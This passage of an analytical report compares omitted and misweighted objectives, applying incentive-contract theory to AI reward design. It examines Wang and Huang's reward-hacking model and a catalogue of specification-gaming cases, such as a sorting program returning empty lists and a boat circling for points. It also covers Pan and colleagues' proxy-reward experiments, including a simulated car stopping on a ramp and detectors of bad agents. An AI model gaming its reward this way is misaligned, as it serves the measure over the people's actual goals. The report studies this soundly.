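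The numerator matters most here. If the school raises the bonus enough to get one more hour on basic skills, it gains B₁, but the teacher withdraws C₁₂/C₂₂ hours from creative thinking, each worth B₂. The bonus should reflect only the net gain, B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂.

Suppose an hour on basic skills is worth $30, an hour on creative thinking is worth $40, and luck plays no part in the scores. If the tasks didn't compete, the school should pay the full $30 for each extra hour's worth of results. If an extra hour on basic skills takes half an hour from creative thinking, the best bonus falls to $10. If it takes three quarters of an hour, the best bonus is zero, even though the tests are perfectly accurate. Beyond that point the formula gives a negative bonus, but penalizing good scores would only encourage teachers to hold scores down, so the best practical bonus is still zero. If teaching basic skills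 made creative thinking easier to teach, the best bonus would be above $30.

### Effort that nobody pays for

A zero bonus makes sense only if people do some work without one. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a worker is content to work up to a certain number of hours for a fixed wage and will divide those hours however the employer asks.

They use this to explain why home remodelling contracts so rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, though delays are common and miserable. Suppose a contractor is willing to work eight hours, and the job's value is the hours spent on care multiplied by the hours spent on speed. For a fixed fee, the homeowner can ask for four hours of each and get 4 × 4 = 16. If there is any bonus for speed, however small, the contractor spends all eight hours on speed and the job is worth 0 × 8 = 0. The best bonus is therefore zero, even for a contractor who doesn't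 mind risk.

This result depends on two strong assumptions. The contractor treats hours on one task as a perfect substitute for hours on the other, and a job done without care has no value. The second assumption makes care the kind of value that is harmful to omit under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. If a punctual but careless job were worth something, a bonus might be worth its cost because it could get the contractor to work more than eight hours.

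Employers can also hire people who will work on tasks their pay doesn't reward. Chaigneau (2026) shows that firms do best to hire managers whose preferences lean towards the parts of the job that are hard to measure. The firm can then tie pay strongly to what it can measure and rely on the manager's preferences for the rest. Chaigneau offers this as a reason why companies committed to environmental and social goals often hire chief executives who care about those goals but pay them little for meeting them.

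Holmstrom and Milgrom cite some evidence about who gets strong incentives. In the electronic components industry, the difficulty of measuring each person's sales was the best predictor of whether a firm used its own sales staff or independent representatives. In fast food, franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive on sales or profit. A franchisee owns the restaurant's long-term value and so has a reason to protect it. Both patterns fit the theory, but neither shows that a stronger bonus would have made employees neglect anything.

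### Putting both errors on one scale

Holmstrom and Milgrom's examples concern missing measures. To compare a missing task with a badly weighted one, we need a model that covers both. Baker's *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) describes any performance measure by two numbers, its risk and its distortion. We can set risk aside for now.

A worker puts effort eᵢ into task i, at a cost of ½eᵢ². Each unit of effort adds fᵢ to the true value and gᵢ to the measure, and the employer pays b for each unit of the measure. The worker gains b·gᵢ from another unit of effort on task i and loses eᵢ, so the worker chooses eᵢ = b·gᵢ. Writing f·g for the sum of all the products fᵢgᵢ, the surplus is

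b(f·g) − ½b²(g·g)

The best b is (f·g)/(g·g), which gives a surplus of ½(f·g)²/(g·g). An employer who could pay for true value directly would get effort f and a surplus of ½(f·f). The ratio of the two is

(f·g)² / ((f·f)(g·g)) = cos²θ

where θ is the angle between f and g, treated as arrows. A measure that points in the same direction as the true objective loses nothing, and one at right angles to it is worthless. Thiele gets the same squared cosine when the employer can't fine workers, although the employer's profit is then at most half of what it could be, because workers keep some of the surplus.

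For four tasks of equal value, the losses are as follows.

| Measure | Surplus lost |
|---|---|
| One weight halved | 6% |
| One weight doubled | 11% |
| One worthless task added at the same weight | 20% |
| One weight tripled | 25% |
| One task omitted | 25% |
| Two tasks omitted | 50% |
| One weight ten times too large | 59% |

As in the content feed, leaving out a task does exactly as much harm as tripling the weight on one. The geometry is the same, except that the feed's total fell with the cosine of the angle, while the surplus here falls with the square of the cosine. When the remaining weights are right, the fraction of the surplus lost by omitting a task equals that task's share of the sum of the squared values. If the omitted task is worth three times as much as each of the other three, the loss is 9/12, or 75%.

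The 59% loss in the table assumes that the employer chooses the best bonus rate for the measure. With one task omitted, that rate is 1, the same as for a perfect measure. With one weight ten times too large, it is only about 0.13. If the employer leaves the rate at 1, the worker puts ten units of effort into the overrated task, and the total effort cost is 51.5 for 13 in value. That is a net loss of 38.5, whereas the best contract would have gained 2. An employer who knew enough to correct the rate would often know enough to fix the weight.

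The model also treats true value as a plain sum, so no task is essential. If the value were the product of the four efforts, omitting one would lose all the value, as it did with the logarithmic budget. The model also assumes that tasks don't compete for effort, so the omitted task gets none only because nobody pays for it. This leaves out workers who would do some of that task unpaid but stop when another task starts to pay.

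### What another measure can repair

Employers often have more than one measure. *Performance Measure Congruity and Diversity in Multi-Task Principal/Agent Relations* (Feltham and Xie, 1994) extends this kind of model to several measures and studies how to combine them. In the geometry above, a second measure lets the employer aim pay in any direction that combines the two arrows, so the loss depends on how close the best combination comes to f.

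Suppose the current measure omits the last of the four tasks, with weights (1, 1, 1, 0). Adding a second measure with weights (1, 2, 1, 0) doesn't help, and neither would adding fifty more like it, because none of them responds to the fourth task. Adding a measure with weights (0, 0, 1, 1) cuts the loss from 25% to 10%, but can't eliminate it because that measure always rewards the third task along with the fourth. To eliminate the loss, the employer needs a measure that isolates the fourth task, either alone or in combination with the others.

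The tenfold weight is easier to fix. If the measure has weights (10, 1, 1, 1) and the employer has a separate record of the first task, subtracting nine times that record gives (1, 1, 1, 1) and removes the loss. A measure with a tripled weight may therefore pass the reweighting test, even though a measure at the same angle with a missing task fails it.

A company can know exactly which task its contract omits and still gain little from adding a measure of it if that measure is noisy. Paying for a noisy measure exposes the worker to risk, so the best bonus is smaller. With rσ² = 4, adding a noisy measure of the fourth task reduces the loss from the omission by only a fifth, from 25% to 20%.

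Matching the weights to the tasks' importance isn't always best. Schnedler (2008), in *When Is It Foolish to Reward for A While Benefiting from B?*, finds that the optimal measure is tilted towards tasks that the worker finds easy, because a noisy measure that responds to easy tasks elicits more effort for the same risk. The discussion-paper version shows that a perfectly aligned measure is sure to beat an equally responsive one only if all tasks are equally difficult and don't affect one another. Some weights that look wrong may therefore be deliberate.

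Firms do seem to use extra measures to balance incentives across tasks. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2004), which studied bonus contracts for managers of car dealerships, reports that firms based the main bonus on the best measure they had and used others for this purpose.

In *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026) study a designer of AI systems whose rewards can refer only to coarse features of an output. For example, the designer might want a reading list with a particular mix of narrow topics but be able to ask only for broad ones. They note that no reward function can then get a single model to produce certain outputs it is capable of. Giving several copies of the model different rewards and merging the results can sometimes produce those outputs. For people, Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly recommend putting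 the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another.

### Do people really neglect what nobody rewards?

Results from field experiments are mixed. In *Teacher Incentives*, Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) studied 100 primary schools in rural Kenya, half of them chosen by lottery for a prize scheme. Teachers could win prizes worth 21% to 43% of a month's salary if their school did well on exams. Scores rose on the exams that counted towards the prizes, but not on others. Teachers had been absent about a fifth of the time, and the scheme didn't improve their attendance. They held more test-preparation sessions, but didn't set more homework or change how they taught. The gains vanished after the scheme ended.

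The teachers added effort where it would raise the score and didn't cut back on anything that Glewwe and colleagues tracked, though the case is often described as one of neglect. In the terms used here, the scheme looks more like a measurement error than an omission, since exam results were a poor indicator of lasting learning.

A larger trial in India found no such problem. Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, compared 200 rural schools in Andhra Pradesh that offered teachers bonuses for improved test scores with 100 that didn't. The bonuses averaged about 3% of annual pay. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.17 higher in language. They also did better in science and social studies, which didn't count toward the bonuses. Teaching the rewarded subjects presumably helped pupils in the unrewarded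 ones, as learning to read helps with science.

The clearest evidence of a trade-off comes from factories. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2013), Hong, Hossain and colleagues offered 126 Chinese factory workers a bonus for quantity and had inspectors secretly check quality. Workers on a flat base wage produced much more, and quality dropped sharply. Workers already on piece rates produced slightly more, with no effect on quality. But piece-rate workers already had a reason to rush before the experiment began, so their null result is less reassuring than it looks.

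Changing the weights can move effort in the other direction. Thiele describes a business school at the University of Rochester that changed its evaluation and rewards in the early 1990s. Teaching improved significantly and research output declined. Other causes are possible, since this is one school with no comparison group, but these results are what the theory predicts when two tasks compete for the same hours.

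On balance, the theory correctly predicts the direction of the effect when tasks compete. It doesn't predict how often they compete, so a designer would have to find that out for each case.

### Carrying the theory over to AI

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the model to AI systems. An output has N qualities, the evaluation covers K of them, with K smaller than N, and the system divides a limited amount of effort among all N. The system acts as if each quality had an *effective weight*:

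- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers quality i
- (1 − λ)wᵢ if it doesn't

Here wᵢ is the quality's true weight, rᵢ is its weight in the reward, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the reward rather than the true objective drives behaviour. The (1 − λ)wᵢ part corresponds to unpaid effort. A quality's *distortion index*, D, is its effective weight divided by its true weight.

Suppose people want a chatbot to be accurate, friendly and willing to admit uncertainty. The reward covers accuracy and friendliness, and λ is 0.8. Returns diminish, so quadrupling the effort on a quality only doubles it.

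| Quality | True weight | Reward weight | Effective weight | D | Best share of effort | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4 | 3 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 76% | 60% |
| Friendliness | 1 | 3 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 5% | 39% |
| Admitting uncertainty | 2 | none | 0.4 | 0.2 | 19% | 1% |

The chatbot is far too friendly and almost never admits uncertainty, and total value is 15% below the best possible. Wang and Huang suggest that developers could calculate D before releasing a system. They could estimate the true weights from experts or users, and the reward weights from the reward model. That would be useful, since an employer can rarely inspect a human contract so closely.

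However, the index is less reliable than they claim. They state that, if all qualities respond to effort in the same way, one with a higher D gets more effort. This holds only if the true weights are also equal. In the table, friendliness has the higher D, but accuracy gets more effort. They also state that a D above 1 means too much effort, but this can fail even when the true weights are equal. Suppose three equally valuable qualities have reward weights of 10, 2 and 0, and λ is 0.5. The second quality has a D of 1.5 but gets 7% of the effort when it should get 33%, because the first takes nearly all of it. It is still true that a quality outside the evaluation never gets more effort than it should.

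Wang and Huang also conclude that unmeasured qualities always have the lowest D and hence "the most severe under-investment." This gives little support to the view that omission is worse, because the ranking follows almost directly from their assumptions, without any result about optimisation. They assume that every measured quality has a positive reward weight, so its D is 1 − λ plus a positive amount, while an unmeasured quality's D is exactly 1 − λ.

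If the assumption fails, the ranking no longer holds. Suppose the chatbot's judge mildly dislikes hedging, so that admitting uncertainty has a reward weight of −0.2. D then falls from 0.2 to 0.12, and the chatbot would admit uncertainty more often if the judge ignored hedging. A weight with the wrong sign is worse than one of the wrong size, but it is easy to imagine in practice.

Even where the ranking holds, it compares how much effort each quality attracts relative to its importance and doesn't measure the resulting harm. With four equally valuable qualities, λ at 0.8 and the same diminishing returns, omitting one quality from an otherwise correct reward loses 8% of the achievable value. Keeping all four but giving one ten times its proper weight loses 33%. The part of the system's effort not driven by the reward reduces the loss from the omission. Without that effort, at λ = 1, the omission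 would lose 13%, and at λ = 0.5 it would lose only 3%.

Their other main claim concerns agents, AI systems that use tools such as web browsers and databases. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, namely whether the agent uses it properly. Pairs of tools add more, such as whether the agent passes the right output from one to the other. If a fraction α of pairs interact, T tools bring at least

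T + αT(T − 1)/2

qualities. Say a tenth of pairs interact and a team can afford two checks per tool. With 10 tools there are about 15 qualities and 20 checks, enough for everything. With 100 tools there are 595 qualities and 200 checks, so coverage is at most 34%. With 1,000 tools it is under 4%. Coverage tends to zero whenever the budget for evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

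The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't establish the paper's further claim that reward hacking grows "without bound." That claim depends on distortion rising as coverage falls, and the earlier result cited for it shows only that some distortion exists. Counting qualities also gives them all equal weight. If most of the unchecked interactions hardly matter, a system with 4% coverage could lose very little.

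An evaluator could also check the finished work as a whole instead of every interaction. Wang and Huang reply that a judge who returns a single score covers only one dimension. But a single score can depend on many qualities, as the delivery company's formula depends on minutes, dollars and crashes. The reward in Wang and Huang's own model is also a weighted sum of K qualities. A judge who looks only at whether the customer's problem got solved may give a score that reflects hundreds of interactions at once, though probably with poor weights. In that case, more tools would bring more misweighting but not necessarily more omission. Wang and Huang propose giving the same model larger and larger sets of tools and measuring what happens to the qualities its evaluation ignores, which could help settle this.

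## Which error explains the documented cases of specification gaming?

Most of the famous cases come from omitted values or faulty measurements, and hardly any come from giving a real value the wrong weight. The best-documented weighting error was in Facebook's formula for ranking posts, which is not among the cases in the famous collections.

*Specification gaming* occurs when a system satisfies its literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, started a public catalogue of such cases in 2018. It began with 30 entries and had about 60 by 2020 (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, *Specification gaming*, 2020). A spreadsheet copy of the catalogue, *Specification Gaming Examples*, lists the original source of each case.

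### Ten cases

The table shows whether each of ten cases passes the reweighting test, which asks if new weights on the existing terms could make the intended behaviour optimal. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects three of the cases (the sorting program, the lens and the jumping creatures) from researchers who evolve programs and virtual creatures by breeding from the highest scorers. According to *Examples of AI's behaving badly*, David Andre and Astro Teller told the soccer robot story to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The robot vacuum case comes from a tweet.

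| Case | What people wanted | What earned reward | What happened | Would new weights fix it? | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | Finish the race quickly | Hitting targets along the route | The boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets | No | Omission |
| Sorting program | Repair a program that sorts lists | Output in sorted order | The program returned an empty list | No | Omission |
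| Lens design | A usable set of lenses | Optical performance | One lens was over 20 metres thick | No | Omission |
| Line-following robot | Follow a path forwards | Staying on the path | The robot reversed along a straight stretch | No | Omission |
| Jumping creatures | Jump high | Height of the block that started lowest | The creatures grew a long pole and somersaulted | No | Measurement error |
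| Robot vacuum | Get around without hitting things | Speed, with a penalty for bumper hits | It drove backwards, because it had no rear bumpers | No | Measurement error |
| Robot hand | Grasp an object | Approval from a person watching through a camera | The hand hovered between the camera and the object | No | Measurement error |
| Bicycle | Ride to a goal | Riding towards the goal | It rode in circles | Yes | Spurious term |
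| Soccer robot | Play soccer well | Touching the ball | It stayed by the ball and vibrated against it | Yes | Spurious term |
| Lego arm | Stack one brick on another | Reaching, grasping and stacking | The arm flipped the brick over | Disputed | Disputed |

The sorting program is the clearest case of omission. The tests checked that the output was in order, but not that it contained the numbers the program had received. An empty list counts as sorted, so it scores as well as a correct answer no matter how much weight the tests carry. The lens is nearly as clear a case. Lehman and colleagues remark that experts often fail to rule out a solution because it is so ridiculous that they never thought of it.

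The jumping creatures exploited two measurements in a row. Their designer first scored the greatest height of a creature's centre of gravity, and some creatures evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. The new creatures had a heavy head on top of a thin pole. They kicked off, fell head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air, which improved the recorded jump almost tenfold without any jumping. Both formulas included height off the ground, which was a sensible thing to want.

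The boat race is easy to misclassify from a summary. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the video game CoastRunners with the game's own score as the reward. The score gives points for hitting targets but none for progress around the course or for finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there, catching fire and ramming other boats, for a score about 20% higher than human players achieved. Krakovna and colleagues describe the targets as an extra reward added to help the boat learn, which suggests that finishing was also rewarded. If it had been, a lower weight on the targets could have fixed the problem, and the error would be a spurious term. OpenAI ran the experiment, so its account should decide the matter, and on that account the error is an omission. Giving each target its own weight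 and setting the lagoon's three to zero might not fix the score, because the boat may well find reappearing targets elsewhere.

### The bicycle that circled

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated bicycle to balance and then to ride to a goal. An untrained agent almost never reaches a distant goal by luck, so they used *shaping*, extra reward for behaviour that seems to lead in the right direction. At first they rewarded riding towards the goal and did not penalise riding away from it. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

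Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, shows why with a toy version. Every step costs 1 point, reaching the goal pays 100, and each step towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. A step forward and a step back then earn

(−1 + 3) + (−1) = +1

Reaching the goal gives a reward only once, so a little over a hundred of these round trips yield more total reward, and the bicycle can repeat them forever.

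If the bonus is b instead of 3, a round trip earns b − 2. With any bonus below 2, going back and forth loses points and riding to the goal is the best strategy, so the toy bicycle passes the reweighting test. The formula included what people cared about, which was arriving at the goal. It had no penalty for riding away, but that isn't an omitted value, because nobody minds the bicycle riding away for a moment if a detour gets it there sooner. The bonus for progress was only meant as a hint, and it was too large.

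There is also a repair that keeps the hint at full strength. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known bugs of this kind to shaping rewards that lack a particular form. To use that form, the designer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), and pays

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount applied to future reward. Without discounting (γ = 1), the potential works like altitude: a walker who returns to the same spot has gained no height, whatever the route. In Klassen's example the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, so a step away now costs an extra 3 and a round trip loses 2 points. Ng and colleagues proved that shaping of this form never changes which policies are optimal.

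### The arm that flipped the brick

Careful readers could disagree about which error explains the case of the Lego arm. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated arm trained to pick up one brick and stack it on another. The published reward gives 0.125 for reaching the first brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1.0 for stacking it. The software counted the brick as grasped when it was at least 3 cm above the table, on the assumption that the arm must be holding a brick at that height. During development, the arm learned to flip the brick over instead of grasping it.

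Krakovna and colleagues describe the reward as depending on the height of the brick's bottom face. They point out that a fuller specification would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. On one reading, the error is an omission because the designers left out these two criteria. In the comments on the LessWrong forum's repost of *Specification gaming*, Krakovna later clarified that the arm got a fixed reward once the bottom face passed 3 cm, and nothing more for going higher.

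The original paper could also be read as describing a measurement error. The formula included stacking and rewarded it four times as much as grasping. Popov and colleagues attribute the flip to a grasping reward "calculated with the wrong reference point on the brick". On this reading, the designers chose the right things to reward but measured one of them badly.

The second reading seems to me to describe the code better, but neither explains why the arm learned to flip the brick instead of stacking it. An episode lasts 150 steps, so at 0.25 a step a flipped brick can earn at most 37.5. Popov and colleagues report that policies which stack reliably earn more than 100. If the published weights were already in place when the arm flipped the brick, stacking was the optimal behaviour and the arm had not yet learned it. The case would then pass the reweighting test without any change of weights,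 and part of the failure would come from the learning process.

Dropping the grasping reward would have removed the incentive to exploit it, but an arm that started with both bricks on the table learned nothing when it was rewarded only for stacking. Popov and colleagues solved this by starting some episodes partway through a successful attempt. The arm then learned the whole task from the stacking reward alone.

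### Simulator bugs

Some entries in the catalogue involve no error in the values. In 1997 the engineer Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The objective was reasonable: stop the plane quickly without putting much stress on the plane, the cable or the pilot. Evolution almost immediately produced near-perfect scores. The winning programs applied a force so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory, and the simulator wrongly recorded it as zero. Changing the weight on stress would not have fixed this simulator error, and adding another value would have helped only if its measurement bypassed the faulty calculation.

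Lehman and colleagues put such cases in a separate group, and a tally of omissions and misweightings should exclude them. They still matter outside simulators. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is a false assumption about the world, as when the designers of a traffic system assume that the road network's software has no security holes.

The boundary between a badly specified objective and a software bug is not always sharp. When a team of physicists used an algorithm to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, it put every atom at the same point in space. Lehman and colleagues class this as a badly specified objective, but one could as easily call it a bug in the physicists' energy model. The physicists patched the model, got another low-energy result that broke a different physical law, and gave up on the collaboration.

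### Facebook's five-point reactions

The clearest public record of a company changing a weight because the weight was causing harm is about Facebook. The Washington Post reporters Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reconstructed the story in *Five points for anger, one for a "like"* (2021), using internal documents that the former employee Frances Haugen disclosed.

Facebook's news feed ranks posts by a score that combines many signals. In 2016 the company added emoji reactions such as "love", "haha", "sad" and "angry" to the like button. From 2017 the ranking formula counted each of these reactions as five likes. The company reasoned that posts that drew many reactions tended to keep people engaged.

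In 2018 Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to four likes. By 2019 its data scientists had found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. Staff proposed several times to give the angry reaction less weight. In 2020 Facebook cut all the reactions to one and a half likes, and that September it set the angry reaction to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two.

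If likes and reactions are the only signals, a post with 300 angry reactions outscores a post with 1,000 likes by 1,500 points to 1,000 under the 2017 weights. The 2018 cut lowers its score to 1,200, which still puts it ahead. It falls behind only when a reaction is worth one and a half likes, which gives it 450 points, and after September 2020 it scores zero. The 2018 cut could therefore have left many pairs of posts in the same order.

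Facebook's data scientists reported that after the last change people saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and that their activity on the site did not drop. This is better evidence than anything in the table, because the company changed a weight in a working system and observed the result. But the finding is internal and known only through leaked documents, so outsiders can't check the analysis.

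Facebook gave every emoji reaction the same five points, although newspaper headlines about five points for anger suggest that it singled out anger for a bonus. Anger was also the rarest of these reactions. A 2020 document put it at 429 million clicks a week, compared with 11 billion for "love" and 63 billion likes. At five points each, "love" would contribute about 55 billion points a week and anger about 2 billion, so on those figures the formula promoted affection far more than rage.

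The objection rebuts the idea that Facebook set out to reward anger, but it is a weaker defense of the formula. Ranking depends on the reactions each post attracts, and angry reactions were concentrated on the posts the company least wanted to spread, so a small share of all clicks could strongly affect how those posts ranked. Giving the reactions equal weight was also part of the mistake. A heart and an angry face are different evidence about whether a post is worth seeing, so the same weight must be wrong for at least one of them.

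If Facebook wanted accuracy for its own sake, the part of its formula that weighted likes, reactions and comments omitted it. When a true post and a false post have identical likes, reactions and comments, no weights on those signals can rank the true one higher. Facebook separately demoted posts that outside fact-checkers had rated false, but fact-checkers can review only a small fraction of posts. Lowering the weight on anger reduced misinformation because the two tended to occur together, but it would have done nothing about a comforting falsehood that people reacted to with hearts.

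So Facebook made both errors, omitting a value and misweighting others, and changing the weights repaired some of the damage from both. Cutting a "love" reaction from the value of five likes to two corrected a weight, but cutting anger to zero amounted to deciding that it should never have counted in a post's favour, which makes it closer to a spurious term than a misweighted one.

### What a count of cases can show

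Of the nine undisputed cases in the table, four are omissions, three are measurement errors and two are spurious terms. None involves a real value with the wrong weight. The cases establish that omission can produce absurd results in many unrelated settings, from lens design to video games. They are weak evidence that omission is more common than misweighting, because of how people choose the cases.

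Lehman and colleagues picked their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions and describe the result as a "greatest hits" collection. A later copy of Krakovna's catalogue, headed *Goal Misgeneralisation*, uses the term specification gaming only for behaviour that is clearly a hack and not merely suboptimal. That rule excludes most misweighting. In the logarithmic budget, giving speed twice the weight of safety wasted less than 6% of the money, and people are unlikely to document a delivery company's loss of that size.

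The Lego paper is an example of this filtering. Popov and colleagues mention three failures in a single sentence, but the catalogue has an entry only for the flip. In one of the other two, the arm picked up the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In the other, it held on to the brick instead of stacking it, because letting go would end the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived. This last failure looks much more like a problem of relative weights than the flip does.

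The tasks also make omission more likely. A reward must have at least two terms to be misweighted, and at least half the rewards in the table have only one. A reward that gives a boat points only for targets cannot misweight targets against finishing. Commercial systems usually combine many signals, as Facebook's feed does, so their designers have many more chances to get a weight wrong.

Some entries are also less reliable than they look. The catalogue describes the bicycle as circling the goal, but Randløv and Alstrøm wrote that it circled its starting point. Another entry describes computer-controlled ships in the game *Elite Dangerous* crafting superweapons. A commenter on *Examples of AI's behaving badly* found an explanation by one of the game's programmers and concluded that the cause was a networking bug, with no learning involved. Perhaps the most repeated story of this kind is about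 a neural network that was meant to spot tanks but learned to recognise the weather or the time of day. That story is not in the catalogue, and *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* concludes that it probably never happened.

Even an accurate catalogue would not show how often gaming occurs, since nobody recorded how many systems were trained without incident. The number of entries also does not measure harm, because a boat that went round in circles and hurt no one would count as one case, the same as Facebook's weights, which affected what billions of people read.

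A fairer comparison would sample reward functions before anyone knew how the systems behaved. Knox and colleagues came close to this in their survey of driving rewards, where they chose published reward functions and then checked the arithmetic. They found reward functions that penalized crashes too lightly, and the catalogue contains no case like that.

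## What happens when researchers plant each error on purpose?

Researchers can compare the two errors directly by building both into the same tasks and training agents on the faulty rewards. Pan and colleagues came close to this in 2022, when they tested nine faulty proxy rewards across four simulated tasks. Both proxies that left out a cost lowered the true reward, but only one of the four misweighted proxies did. This is the most direct evidence that omission is worse, but it is weaker than it appears.

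### Nine faulty proxies

In the traffic task, the agent drives a few cars among simulated human drivers, where an on-ramp joins a highway or at a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to one. In the COVID task, it raises, lowers or maintains the level of social distancing rules, on a five-stage scale, for a simulated population modelled on Austin, Texas. It sees test results but not the true number of infections. In the glucose task, it gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, and in the Atari task it flies a plane in the game Riverraid.

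Pan and colleagues trained agents on each proxy and scored them on the true reward. They sorted the proxies into three classes, the first of which is misweighting, as defined in this report. An *ontological* error uses different quantities from the true reward to capture the same concept, such as using average speed to measure congestion. A *scope* error measures the right thing over too small an area or time, as when a city monitors only its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets.

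| Task | Fault in the proxy | Their class | True reward fell? | Sudden drop? | Our class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Misweighting | No | No | Misweighting |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Misweighting | Yes | Yes | Misweighting |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes | Measurement error |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes | Omission or measurement error |
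| COVID | Penalty for harm to health too small | Misweighting | No | No | Misweighting |
| COVID | Political cost ignored | Ontological | Yes | Yes | Omission |
| Atari | Weight on smooth movement too small | Misweighting | No | No | Misweighting |
| Atari | Penalty for shooting added | Ontological | No | No | Spurious term |
| Glucose | Health risk replaces cost | Ontological | Yes | No | Omission |

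The last column is our own recoding, and others might code some rows differently. The scope error is an omission if traffic away from the merge counts as a separate value, and it should count as one if the agent can move congestion there.

In the glucose example, the true reward is the expected bill for hospital visits and insulin for a patient who is short of money. The proxy is a medical measure of the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, so it roughly tracks hospital visits but leaves out the price of insulin. Larger agents reduced the risk further by giving more insulin. Pan and colleagues put an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at 32 cents, so preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 units, but the larger agents' treatment still cost more overall.

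A patient with good insurance might have preferred that treatment. The COVID result also depends on what the experimenters chose to value. Larger agents tightened the rules earlier than smaller ones and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, which many epidemiologists would have called good policy. The larger agents scored badly because the true reward included a penalty for the political damage of imposing restrictions when the public could see little sign of infection.

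### The car that would not merge

When researchers replaced commute time with average speed as the objective, small agents learned to merge their car into the highway traffic, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger agents stopped the car on the ramp and left it there.

Suppose 20 cars each have a kilometre to travel. If the ramp car merges, all 20 drive at 20 metres per second and each trip takes 50 seconds. If it stops, the other 19 can drive at 22 metres per second. Average speed rises from 20 to 20.9 metres per second, so the proxy improves. But if the stopped car waits for an hour, the average trip time is 223 seconds and keeps growing for as long as the car stays there.

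The proxy includes the stopped car's speed and gives it the same weight as every other car's. But it wrongly treats every extra metre per second as equally valuable, when the first few shorten a trip far more than the last few. This is the problem of linear returns again, so the agent gives up one car's speed entirely for a small gain spread over many others.

A heavier penalty on acceleration is unlikely to help, because a parked car doesn't accelerate. Counting the ramp car's speed twice would fix this example, but with 39 other cars on the highway, its speed would have to count almost four times. No single weight suits every level of traffic, so I would still call this a measurement error.

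### Sudden drops as agents grow

Pan and colleagues varied the number of parameters in their agents by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. Larger agents tended to score higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward. For four of the five harmful proxies, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain size, as the agent switched to a different strategy. The researchers call this a *phase transition*. Someone who tested only the smaller traffic agents would have seen cars merging normally and had little reason to expect larger agents to block the ramp.

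One of the four sudden drops came from a misweighted proxy, the one that penalized lane changes too little. So even a proxy that includes a value can fail without warning if the weight is wrong. A plausible reason is that small agents can't find the strategy that exploits the wrong weight.

Kinds of capability other than model size also mattered. When Pan and colleagues let the traffic agent control its acceleration more finely, the proxy score stayed about the same and the true reward fell. Giving the COVID agent better information through more testing also lowered the true reward slightly.

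A positive correlation between the proxy and the true reward gave little protection, since in most cases the two were still positively correlated when the true reward was falling. The only negative correlation came from using speed as the proxy for commute time on the merge network.

Pan and colleagues tested whether a monitor could catch the bad agents by comparing each agent's actions with those of a smaller agent they trusted. They scored each detector by how often it would rate a bad agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing gets 50%. A detector based on the average difference in actions was worse at catching the omission, scoring 45% on the missing political cost compared with 81% and 89% on the two misweighted traffic proxies. Another, based on the range of differences during a run, was better at catching the omission, scoring 88% compared with 76% and 74% on the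 misweightings.

### What the tally is worth

Leaving aside the other kinds of error, Pan and colleagues tested four misweightings and two omissions. Three of these six proxies did harm, including both omissions. If the kind of error made no difference, there would be a one in five chance of both omissions being among the harmful three. Counting the scope error as a third omission lowers that chance to about one in nine, but the sample is still tiny.

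The count of harmless misweightings is also doubtful. The Atari proxy that underweighted smooth movement looked harmless in agents of different sizes. But when Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer on a misweighting of this kind, the true reward rose at first and then fell. If that counts as harm, two of the four misweightings were harmful. They also labelled as problematic 7 of 10 agents trained on a misweighted proxy on the merge network. If this was the proxy that underpenalised acceleration, it may not have been harmless either. But the labels compare agents with one another, so "problematic" may only mean worse than the rest.

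A more serious problem is that no value was both misweighted and omitted. In the COVID task, the misweighted proxy gave too little weight to health, while the incomplete one left out political cost. The difference in results could come from the kind of error, the value it affected, or how far off the weight was. A fairer experiment would lower one value's weight in steps to zero and test agents of several sizes at each step.

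Later work hasn't filled this gap. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) plants the errors separately in a control task, leaving interaction terms out of the reward model in one test and fixing weights at incorrect values in another. But it sets the incorrect weights on the three features that the task uses least, where a mistake is least likely to matter.

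### The same simulators, reused

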